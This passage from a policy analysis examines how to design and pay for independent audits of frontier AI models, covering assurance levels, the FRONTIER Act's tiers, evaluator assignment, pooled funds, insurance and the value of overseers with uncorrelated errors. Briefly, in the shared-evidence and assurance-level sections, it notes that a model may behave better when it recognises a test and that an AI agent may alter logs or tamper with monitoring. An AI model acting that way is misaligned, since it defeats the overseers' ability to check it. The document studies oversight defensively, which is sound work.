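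A floor would still allow a second, independent audit, but it would also keep some of the duplication that companies want to avoid. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which may be hard when a state requires more frequent audits but gives its auditors less access. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be fairer than comparing them as a whole.

States could also reduce the duplication themselves. Illinois, for example, could accept the records a federal auditor had gathered, have its own auditor judge them, and pay for new tests only on the risks it considered most serious. A developer would then prepare most of its evidence once, and the state would not automatically repeat a federal auditor's mistake.

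## Tiered review, assigned evaluators and pooled payment

In tiered review, the number or depth of checks rises with the risk. A state that reused a federal auditor's records and paid for new tests only on the most serious risks would be using a small version of it. Other designs divide the work between overseers or change who picks and pays them. These designs are all meant to keep the protection of independent overseers at a lower cost, but each leaves the overseers dependent on a single decision, institution or body of evidence.

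### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Each level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, given how long the audit lasted, what the auditor could see and how much it had to rely on the company's word.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
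| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
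| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal processes, with continuous monitoring | Very skilled deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

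Brundage and colleagues stressed that the costs are very uncertain. They thought AAL-1 was already possible, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not settle which developers should eventually be held to the higher levels.

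The levels mostly measure the depth of an audit, not the independence of overseers from one another. One small team can do an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, a lead auditor may bring in specialists but takes responsibility for the whole audit. Only AAL-4 explicitly calls for several teams with "no shared dependencies". A company could therefore reach AAL-2 with a single set of methods, and problems those methods miss could go undetected. A regulator that wants a second, different team has to ask for it separately.

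### Tiers by size in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by size. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Large developers would also need an annual compliance audit, and very large ones would need a licensed IVO as well.

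The IVO would report at least every six months. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use.

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, defended the tiers in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying that the bill covers a handful of companies that build the most powerful models and spares start-ups. Brundage and colleagues accept that tiers based on revenue and spending are simpler to administer than tiers based on capability, and that companies can predict which tier they will fall into.

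But a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. To enter a higher tier, a developer must pass both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products. A company like that could spend tens of billions of dollars on a frontier model and stay in the lowest tier as long as its revenue was under $50 million. If it never released the model, it would not even have to publish a report on it, although a model can do harm during internal use.

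The thresholds have also changed considerably. The June 2026 draft required IVO audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill raised the revenue threshold to $5 billion and added the spending test. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would have needed an IVO under the draft but not under the bill, even though its models would have been just as dangerous.

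### Europe's exemption for similar models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets tiers by comparing models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show how they comply with the AI Act. Meta and China's AI companies had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for each systemic risk, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

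The code allows two exceptions. A developer can proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It can also do so if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the developer considers acceptable.

To use the second exception, the developer has to establish three things about the risk in question. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on quick benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must not know of any change in design or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

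This sensibly avoids retesting a model after a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The reference can also be a model that was on the market before the code appeared, in which case perhaps no outsider has examined either model. And quick benchmarks can make two models look alike if the test software limits the performance of both, as Astra's very different scores with two harnesses suggest.

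Small differences can add up. If each model in a series could score one point above the last without anyone calling the change material, the tenth successor could score ten points above the original. Regulators could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that outsiders tested.

### When everything depends on the tier

A mistake in assigning the tier can undo whatever the upper tier achieves. Let m be the share of dangerous models that someone wrongly puts in the lower tier, l the share of serious flaws that the light review there misses, and d the share that the upper tier misses. Then:

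overall miss rate = (1 − m) × d + m × l

Suppose models in the lower tier get a light review that misses 40% of flaws, while models in the upper tier get two independent deep reviews that each miss 5%, and so together miss 0.25%. If 10% of dangerous models are wrongly placed in the lower tier, the overall miss rate is 4.2%, and about 95% of the misses come from the misplaced models. A third deep review would lower the overall rate only to 4.0%.

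Having a second person or body also assign the tier would help much more. If a model goes to the lower tier only when two independent assigners agree, 1% of dangerous models would go there and the overall miss rate would fall to 0.65%. But more safer models would get unnecessary deep reviews. If each assigner wrongly sends 10% of safer models to the upper tier, the two together send 19%. If the light review is one AAL-1 audit at $450,000 and the deep review is two AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, the second assigner would add about $2.2 million in unnecessary reviews for every 16 safer models.

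The second assigner is useful only if it uses different evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that rules based on the computing used in a model's initial training do not count later reinforcement learning or the computing used to run the model. Tests of general ability can miss a narrow model trained on dangerous data. One assigner could therefore look at total computing and the other at specific hazards. Regulators should also send a few lower-tier models to deep review at random, since that is the only way to learn how often both assigners are wrong.

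### A lead reviewer and a critic

When two overseers examine the same product, they needn't do the same amount of work. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has long divided assessments between a lead reviewer, called the rapporteur, and a co-rapporteur.

When a company applies to sell a new medicine throughout the EU, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) human medicines committee appoints two of its members, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, to lead the evaluation. Committee members come from national medicines agencies, and the committee takes their countries' expertise into account when appointing the two. The company does not choose them. It pays its fee to the EMA, which passes part of it to the national agencies that do the work.

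Traditionally, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur each led a team that wrote a full assessment of the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. They had the first 80 days of a 210-day timetable, which excludes the time the company spends answering questions. The committee then turned their concerns into a single list of questions for the company. The co-rapporteur can now critique the rapporteur's report instead of writing a second full assessment. For generic medicines, the committee usually appoints only a rapporteur. If the committee can't reach a consensus, it votes, and members who disagree can put their reasons on record.

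A critique costs less than a second assessment but is less independent. In the earlier example of a $1 million assessment, the tests missed 10% of serious flaws, and the overseer misread the evidence for 10% of the rest. Suppose a critique costs $150,000 and, for another $100,000, the critic can order extra tests that reveal half of the flaws the first tests missed.

| Arrangement | Cost | Serious flaws missed |
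|---|---|---|
| One full assessment | $1 million | 19% |
| One assessment and a critique | $1.15 million | 10.9% |
| One assessment, a critique and tests the critic orders | $1.25 million | 6.0% |
| Two independent assessments with shared preparation | $1.6 million | 3.6% |

In this example, a critic who can order tests provides most of the benefit of a second team for about two-fifths of the extra cost. Using critics also takes fewer experts. If 18 frontier models a year each got a second team the size of the one Apollo sent to OpenAI, about 42 more people would be needed, while critics doing a quarter of that work would number about 10.

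The main danger is that the critic accepts the lead reviewer's view of which questions matter, like a nurse who confirms a colleague's calculation without repeating it. Before opening the lead's report, critics should therefore write down the risks and tests they expect it to cover. The lead also must not choose the critic. Brundage and colleagues' lead auditor and the FRONTIER Act's IVO can both hire specialist subcontractors, but these differ from critics because they widen what the lead can examine and leave the lead in charge of the verdict.

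The system also depends on a few strong teams. When the UK left the EU, the EMA had to find new reviewers for more than 370 medicines that British agencies had been handling. AI oversight would be at least as vulnerable if one of its few large evaluators closed.

### Shared evidence, separate verdicts

Overseers can also work as equals from the same evidence, as OECD members do with chemical data. One team runs the tests and keeps the code, settings, full transcripts and a record of the model version. Each overseer then scores the material and records its verdict before seeing anyone else's.

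This works because much of an overseer's job is judgement. The log may show that an agent sent a customer's password to a stranger, but overseers still have to decide how serious that is, how often it would happen in ordinary use and whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. They can disagree about those questions without anyone running the model again.

Sharing the evidence also makes careless or lenient overseers easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If one overseer repeatedly finds no breach in transcripts where four others find a serious one, a supervisor can ask that overseer to explain. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality.

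Mistakes of interpretation stay with the overseer who makes them, but mistakes in the evidence reach everyone:

- The developer may release a different version from the one the testers examined.
- A fault in the test software may lower the model's scores.
- The tests may leave out a risk, or the testers may put too little effort into drawing out the model's abilities.
- The model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual.
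- A person or an AI agent may have removed or altered some of the logs.

Overseers can check for some of these errors. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deployed. To look for missing logs, an overseer could pick 150 runs at random from the developer's records of computing use and ask for their transcripts. If 2% of the transcripts were missing, the overseer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing transcript.

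That check fails if the computing records are incomplete too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that reliable records are technically difficult to keep. Each overseer also needs a small budget for its own tests, to look for what the shared tests left out.

### Assignment by lot or by a public body

Even when evidence is shared, a developer can still hire a lenient overseer to judge it. Random assignment was part of the Gujarat reform that sharply reduced false passes, and an AI regulator could similarly assign evaluators at random or choose them itself.

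Suppose four of five licensed evaluators would each pass a flawed model 20% of the time, and the fifth would pass it 60% of the time. A developer that knows which one is lenient can choose it and have a 60% chance of a pass. Assigning evaluators by lot would cut that chance to 28%, but the lenient evaluator would still be reviewing models.

A lottery is hard to manipulate but takes no account of skill, so it could assign biologists to test a model's hacking ability. A public body can match evaluators to the work, but developers or politicians may press it to favour certain evaluators. The two methods can be combined by having the public body approve a list of evaluators for each risk, remove any with a conflict of interest, and then choose from the list by lottery. The lottery would add little in a specialism with only two qualified teams.

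Random assignment would also help to reveal lenient evaluators, but slowly. If six companies each released three models a year, five evaluators would average fewer than four assessments each per year, so a regulator would need years to identify a lenient one from its pass rate. Repeat assessments or planted flaws would reveal leniency faster.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, such as Fathom (2026), put more trust in competition and the threat of losing a licence. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also values the flexibility of licensing IVOs. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

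But assigned IVOs could still choose their own methods, and a regulator could give more work to those that find the most problems. Revoking a licence after a failure is also a poor safeguard against catastrophe, because the harm has already happened. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### A pooled fund

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not make the fee for a compliance audit depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues consider bans on such fees necessary but insufficient, since an auditor can still hope for repeat business.

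As a further safeguard, other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once the client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. This rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an evaluator that worked equally for six developers and had no other clients would get almost 17% of its fees from each.

A pooled fund would keep evaluators from being paid directly by the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggested that leading companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators, with a protected channel for them to report interference. Siegel-Singh favours a pool funded by companies and governments, and Anthropic has endorsed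 the idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, one company's contribution would pay for 10 to 50 AAL-2 audits. The fund would therefore run out of evaluators before it ran out of money. It could spend some of the money on training more evaluators, which no single developer has much reason to pay for.

The fund would also have great power over evaluators, because it could become their only large customer. Koivula and Tlaie want it to maintain a list of approved methods that can change over time. If its managers were slow to approve a new method, every evaluator would have a reason to keep using the old ones. Dividing the money between two or three funds with separate boards would reduce this danger but require more administration.

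Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, should provide the fund's first money. If contributions were voluntary, though, companies that disliked the fund's choices could stop making them. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but evaluators would still need a legal right of access to models.

### Limits on changing auditors, and a public register

A developer that can dismiss its evaluator at any time can punish an unfavourable verdict. A fixed term would protect the evaluator, especially if the developer needed a regulator's consent to end it early. The FRONTIER Act's provisions on auditors and IVOs do not restrict dismissal in this way, although officials could add such rules when they set up the licensing system.

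An evaluator's term should also be limited, because long relationships create dependence. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators after a set period, as the UK does with the auditors of listed companies. Those companies must invite competing bids at least every ten years and change auditors after twenty. In AI, a few years would cover several generations of models. Each new evaluator brings new methods but has to learn the developer's systems first. Term limits are also weak on their own. Gujarat had them before the reform, and false passes were still common.

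A public register would let developers keep their choice of evaluator but make shopping for a lenient one visible. The developer would enter the model, the risk being evaluated and the evaluator's name before each evaluation began, and afterwards add the verdict or the reason the evaluation was stopped.

Medicine offers some evidence that such registers work. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register trials and their main measures in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

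The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring a developer, when it releases a model, to publish each assessment of catastrophic risk carried out under its own safety framework, along with the results. But a developer might argue that an informal trial with an evaluator did not count as an assessment. Requiring evaluators to file their own entries would make omissions easier to catch.

A register could discourage voluntary testing, because a developer that had to publish its failures might avoid demanding evaluators. One answer is to publish the existence of an evaluation immediately but delay the details until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

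### Auditing the auditors

Someone also has to notice when an overseer does poor work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than the civil service, and its standards would need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. Inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

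Evidence from accounting is encouraging. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

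But an auditor may try to compromise its supervisor. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019, it paid a $50 million penalty for using that information and for cheating in staff exams. A supervisor of AI evaluators would recruit from the same small pool as the evaluators do, so it would need strict rules about staff who leave.

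A supervisor can also spread its own mistakes. If its standards leave out a risk, every auditor can ignore that risk and remain accredited. Brundage and colleagues want people from outside the AI and auditing industries to be well represented on the board, and several governments to have a say in appointing it. As a limited outside check, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on the IVOs' number, capacity and independence, though not on the quality of individual assessments.

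### Compulsory insurance

Insurance has supported independent inspection before. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie describe. The TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices, began with this association.

The essay from AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for harm has reason to want an accurate assessment and to charge careless developers more. IVOs would risk much less under the FRONTIER Act, because a victim of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

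One objection is that insurers don't know how to judge frontier models. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophic losses. Insurers would probably hire the same scarce evaluators as everyone else. They could pay for a thorough test without being experts themselves, but they would have to know which evaluators to believe. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

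The more serious objection is that insurers have too little incentive to prevent losses that far exceed their coverage. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, but the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A $5 million testing programme would cut the annual chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.3%. That would save society an expected $200 million a year but the insurer only $2 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

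Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Koivula and Tlaie also point to the global scale of possible AI harms. The United States requires nuclear operators to insure each plant site for $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the reactor operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A compulsory AI scheme of this kind would give developers a reason to care about one another's safety, but the public would still bear any loss above the limit.

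Developers could also shop for an undemanding insurer, but they would find fewer of these than undemanding auditors, because an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk. This incentive is weaker if insurers all rely on the same estimate of the risk. Compulsory insurance is therefore a reasonable way to fund checks for hacking accidents or data leaks, but it should not determine how much testing a model gets for biological weapons.

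The designs compare as follows on the four main costs of having several overseers.

| Design | Repeated testing | Conflicting verdicts | Choice of lenient overseers | Shortage of experts | What all overseers still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered review | Less for lower tiers | Little effect | Developers may aim for a lower tier instead | Frees experts for riskier models | The decision about the tier |
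| Lead reviewer and critic | Avoids a second full assessment | The appointing body can settle them | Reduced if neither the developer nor the lead picks the critic | Needs fewer people than two teams | The lead's choice of risks and tests |
| Shared evidence, separate verdicts | Much less | Remain, but are easier to trace | Lenient judgements stand out | Needs fewer testers | The tests and logs |
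| Assignment by lot or public body | Some extra set-up | Little effect | Much reduced | Can direct experts to where they are needed | The list of approved evaluators |
| Pooled fund | Little effect by itself | Little effect | Ends the developer's control of fees | Can pay for training | The fund's managers and approved methods |
| Term limits and a public register | Set-up recurs at each change | Become public | Easier to see | Some time lost at each change | Complete and honest entries |
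| Auditor of auditors | Some repeat audits | Common standards narrow them | Penalties discourage leniency | Inspectors come from the same small pool | The supervisor's standards |
| Compulsory insurance | May add insurers' own tests | Little effect | Discouraged up to the policy limit | Insurers compete for the same evaluators | Insurers' estimates of the risk |

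## When another independent overseer is worth its price

None of these designs determines how much independence to pay for. That requires deciding whether to add another overseer and whether to pay to make the existing ones less alike. Adding a second team may cost millions of dollars, for example, while hiding the first team's verdict from the second costs almost nothing.

### Adding an overseer

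Suppose one overseer already examines a model, a regulator is considering a second, and either could block the release. The decision depends on seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw when it reaches the overseers.
- m is the share of serious flaws that each overseer misses.
- a is the share of sound models that each overseer wrongly fails.
- r is the correlation between the overseers' errors.
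- L is the loss from releasing a flawed model.
- D is the cost of wrongly delaying a sound model.
- K is the cost of the second review.

The first overseer alone misses m of the flaws. By the earlier formula for joint misses, with m as the miss rate, the second overseer catches m × (1 − m) × (1 − r) of all flaws that the first one missed. Multiplying it by the chance of a flaw and the loss gives the gain from the second review:

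gain = p × m × (1 − m) × (1 − r) × L

The second overseer also wrongly stops some sound models that the first would have passed. The same algebra gives the full cost:

cost = K + (1 − p) × a × (1 − a) × (1 − r) × D

A second overseer is worth adding when the gain exceeds the cost. Both include the factor (1 − r), so a second overseer that works differently from the first catches more flaws but also causes more false alarms.

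As an illustration, let p be 2%, m 20%, a 5%, K $2 million and D $50 million.

| Correlation | Extra flaws caught per 100 flawed models | Extra delays per 100 sound models | Cost per model reviewed | Loss above which the second overseer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4.8 | $4.33 million | $1.35 billion |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.4 | $3.16 million | $1.98 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | $2.23 million | $6.98 billion |

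A second review has a break-even loss of about $730 million even when it is free (K = 0), at any correlation below 1. For smaller losses, its false alarms cost more than its extra catches save.

K should also include the value of the other work the second team could have done. For example, the team could have been the first overseer of a model that nobody has examined, where it would catch 80 of every 100 serious flaws. A second overseer adds only 8 at a correlation of 0.5.

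### Making existing overseers less alike

Now suppose two overseers already examine every model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Reducing that to zero would catch 8 more of every 100 serious flaws and delay 2.4 more of every 100 sound models. In general:

value of lower correlation = (fall in r) × [p × m × (1 − m) × L − (1 − p) × a × (1 − a) × D]

If L is $5 billion, the extra catches are worth $8 million per model and the extra false alarms cost about $1.2 million. Full independence would therefore be worth up to $6.8 million per model.

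Adding a third overseer would often be less worthwhile than making the first two independent. In one standard statistical model of flaws that vary in difficulty (the beta-binomial), 12% of flaws get past two overseers with a correlation of 0.5. Adding a third that is just as correlated lowers that to 8.8%, while making the first two independent lowers it to 4%.

Independence can even make up for a lack of skill. An overseer that misses 60% of flaws, independently of the first overseer, catches as many of the flaws the first one missed as an overseer that misses only 20% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI safety techniques, and recommends that researchers often favour less correlated techniques over more reliable ones. It analyses the correlations only in theory, so it does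 not establish how large they are.

### How often human reviewers miss the same things

Breast screening offers some of the best measurements of how often two readers miss the same case, because many of the cancers that both miss are found later. In the Dutch programme, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's opinion, and during the period studied either could recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found 82 more, but also recalled another 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Doctors diagnosed a further 162 cancers before the next screening, about two years later. If the two readers missed equally often and all of those later cancers were misses, the correlation between their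 misses was about 0.5.

The figure is similar in Norway. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Of the cancers that screening found, 23% were flagged by only one radiologist. Neither radiologist had flagged another 735 cancers, which emerged before the next screening.

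However, some of those tumours weren't visible at screening. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew the diagnosis could see 20% to 25% of such cancers on the earlier images. If only that share counts as misses, the correlation falls to about 0.2 in both countries. Estimates for AI overseers would depend just as much on what counts as a miss, for example when a flaw appears only after an update.

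The Dutch false alarms were more strongly correlated than the misses, with a correlation of about 0.77 if both readers were equally prone to false alarms. The calculation should use separate correlations for misses and false alarms where they are available. With 0.5 for misses and 0.77 for false alarms, the break-even loss in the illustration falls from $1.98 billion to about $1.58 billion.

A different kind of reader can add more than another radiologist. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, estimated what would happen if radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read them. One radiologist found 63.9% of cancers. Adding a second radiologist would raise this to 68.8%, and adding two radiographers would raise it to 75.2%. But the radiographers would also refer about 760 more women to find 87 more cancers, while the second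 radiologist would refer 158 more to find 38. Lower correlation between readers would be expected to produce this pattern, but the study compared adding two radiographers with adding only one radiologist, and the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion.

Hiding the first reviewer's opinion from the second is an easy way to make their verdicts less correlated. Coolen and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch comparison in which blinding the second reader increased both the number of cancers found and the number of false alarms. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports that firearm examiners in a European study had five times the odds of disagreeing with a colleague when they did not know the colleague's conclusion. This suggests that examiners who knew the conclusion often deferred to it, though it does not prove that the blind examiners were more accurate.

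A joint discussion of disputed cases can then remove some of the false alarms. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women, the two readers found cancer in 0.68% and 0.63% of the women. Their consensus found it in 0.78%, with no more false alarms than the more cautious reader had raised alone. But discussion may also discard correct warnings. Of the 911 cancers that emerged between screenings in Norway, 117 were in women whose images at least one reader had flagged and the consensus had dismissed.

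Some misses are partly due to chance, so the same reviewer may catch them on a second look. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match repeated the error in 30% of cases, compared with an overall error rate of 8.8%. That implies a correlation of only about 0.23 between an examiner's two attempts. Before hiring a second team, an AI regulator could therefore have the first team repeat a sample of its work to see how much chance contributes to its misses.

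### Programs written separately

Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and act on the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the classic test of whether they do.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many tests as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

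Using two universities did not prevent this, since shared faults affected programs from both. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They cautioned that their result came from one application and did not mean the method was useless.

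*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents built on models from several companies. The agents worked from the same specification and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs used the same faulty shortcut to find the smallest circle around three points.

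Ron and colleagues also found that a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That supports using several versions, but one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting works well against a single bad program. Voting helped little when two of the three programs shared the common fault. The worst trios failed 419 times, close to the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile.

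*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

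### AI judges

The AI models that grade test results share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. Ten judges built on smaller, openly available models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By one statistical measure, the ten provided only as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

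More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between frontier judges and the smaller open ones was 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge.

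When one model grades another, it misses errors that they share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers, which made weaker models look better than they were.

Mixing strong and weak judges did not always help. On those questions, Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of the three frontier judges was 93.3% accurate, while that of a mixed group of eleven was 91.5% accurate, although the mixed group's errors were much less correlated. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better. Weak judges can outvote strong ones under majority rule, but they cannot cancel a strong judge's objection if any one judge can block. A weaker but different overseer is therefore more useful as an extra source of objections than as an extra vote.

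### Which quantities overseers can estimate

The cost of a review is the easiest to estimate, since some evaluators publish their prices or budgets. Developers know roughly what a delay would cost them, but have a reason to exaggerate it. Error rates and correlations could be estimated by testing overseers on a mix of sound models and models with planted flaws, but this would take many flaws. If two overseers each miss 20% of 100 planted flaws, they would both miss about 4 of the same flaws if their misses were independent, and about 12 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. With only 20 flaws, those numbers would fall to about 1 and 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results would also apply only to the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

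An estimate of joint misses based on how much the overseers' findings overlap can be badly wrong, because it assumes that the overseers are independent. For the Norwegian radiologists, this method gives an estimate of about 52 cancers missed by both. The true figure was at least about 150, even counting only tumours visible on the earlier images.

Nobody can measure the chance or size of an unprecedented catastrophe in this way. But the decision depends almost entirely on p × L, the expected loss before anyone outside the company checks the model. In the illustration, the second overseer pays for itself if the expected loss exceeds about $27 million per model at a correlation of 0, $40 million at 0.5 and $140 million at 0.9. A regulator can often judge whether the expected loss is well above or below such a figure without knowing p and L precisely.

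### Where the rule is weakest

An average loss in dollars is a poor guide to harm that nobody can reverse or pay for. A company can release a wrongly delayed model next month, but it can't recall every copy of a dangerous model's weights once it has published them. Whoever decides may also bear little of the loss. For example, a developer whose liability is capped at $1 billion would reject the second overseer in all three rows of the table.

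For the worst harms, it makes more sense to limit the share of flaws that every overseer misses, and look for the cheapest way to meet that limit, than to treat the loss as infinite, which would justify any number of overseers. Independence is most valuable where the public can tolerate the fewest misses. If each overseer misses 20% of flaws and the limit is 1%, three independent overseers are enough, but it would take 47 in the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5.

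Developers may also become more or less careful when a second overseer is added. In the illustration, 0.4% of models are released with a serious flaw when there is one overseer. Adding a second, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, lowers that to 0.24%. But if the developer then relaxes its own testing, and the share of models reaching the overseers with a serious flaw (p) rises from 2% to 3.3%, the release rate returns to 0.4%. Developers can also respond by taking more care, as Gujarat's factories did when they cut their pollution after auditors began reporting more honestly. A regulator should therefore track how many flaws reach the overseers, as well as how many they catch.

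Delay can harm users as well as the developer, for example when a model would help defenders repair software or doctors diagnose disease. If D is $500 million instead of $50 million, the break-even loss at a correlation of 0.5 rises from $1.98 billion to $8.5 billion. Full independence lowers the break-even loss only to $7.9 billion, because false alarms now make up most of the cost. The best remedy is to examine each objection quickly before it blocks a release. If the second review delays every release, the cost of that delay belongs in K.

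A second review is harder to justify for flaws that developers can repair cheaply after release. Suppose a flaw would cost $3 billion if nobody fixed it, but an early repair would prevent half of the damage. The remaining $1.5 billion is enough to justify an independent second overseer, but not one with a correlation of 0.5 with the first. Monitoring after release may be better value for such flaws. It also covers later changes to the AI system, which Brundage and colleagues warn can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

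### A dangerous-capability test and a hiring audit

A second overseer might test whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the loss would be $100 billion and the other figures are as in the illustration, adding an overseer with a correlation of 0.5 is worthwhile when the chance of a serious flaw exceeds about 1 in 2,500. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is about 1 in 700. Someone who opposes the second review because of its cost would need good evidence that the chance is below the threshold, and such evidence is unlikely to exist for a new model.

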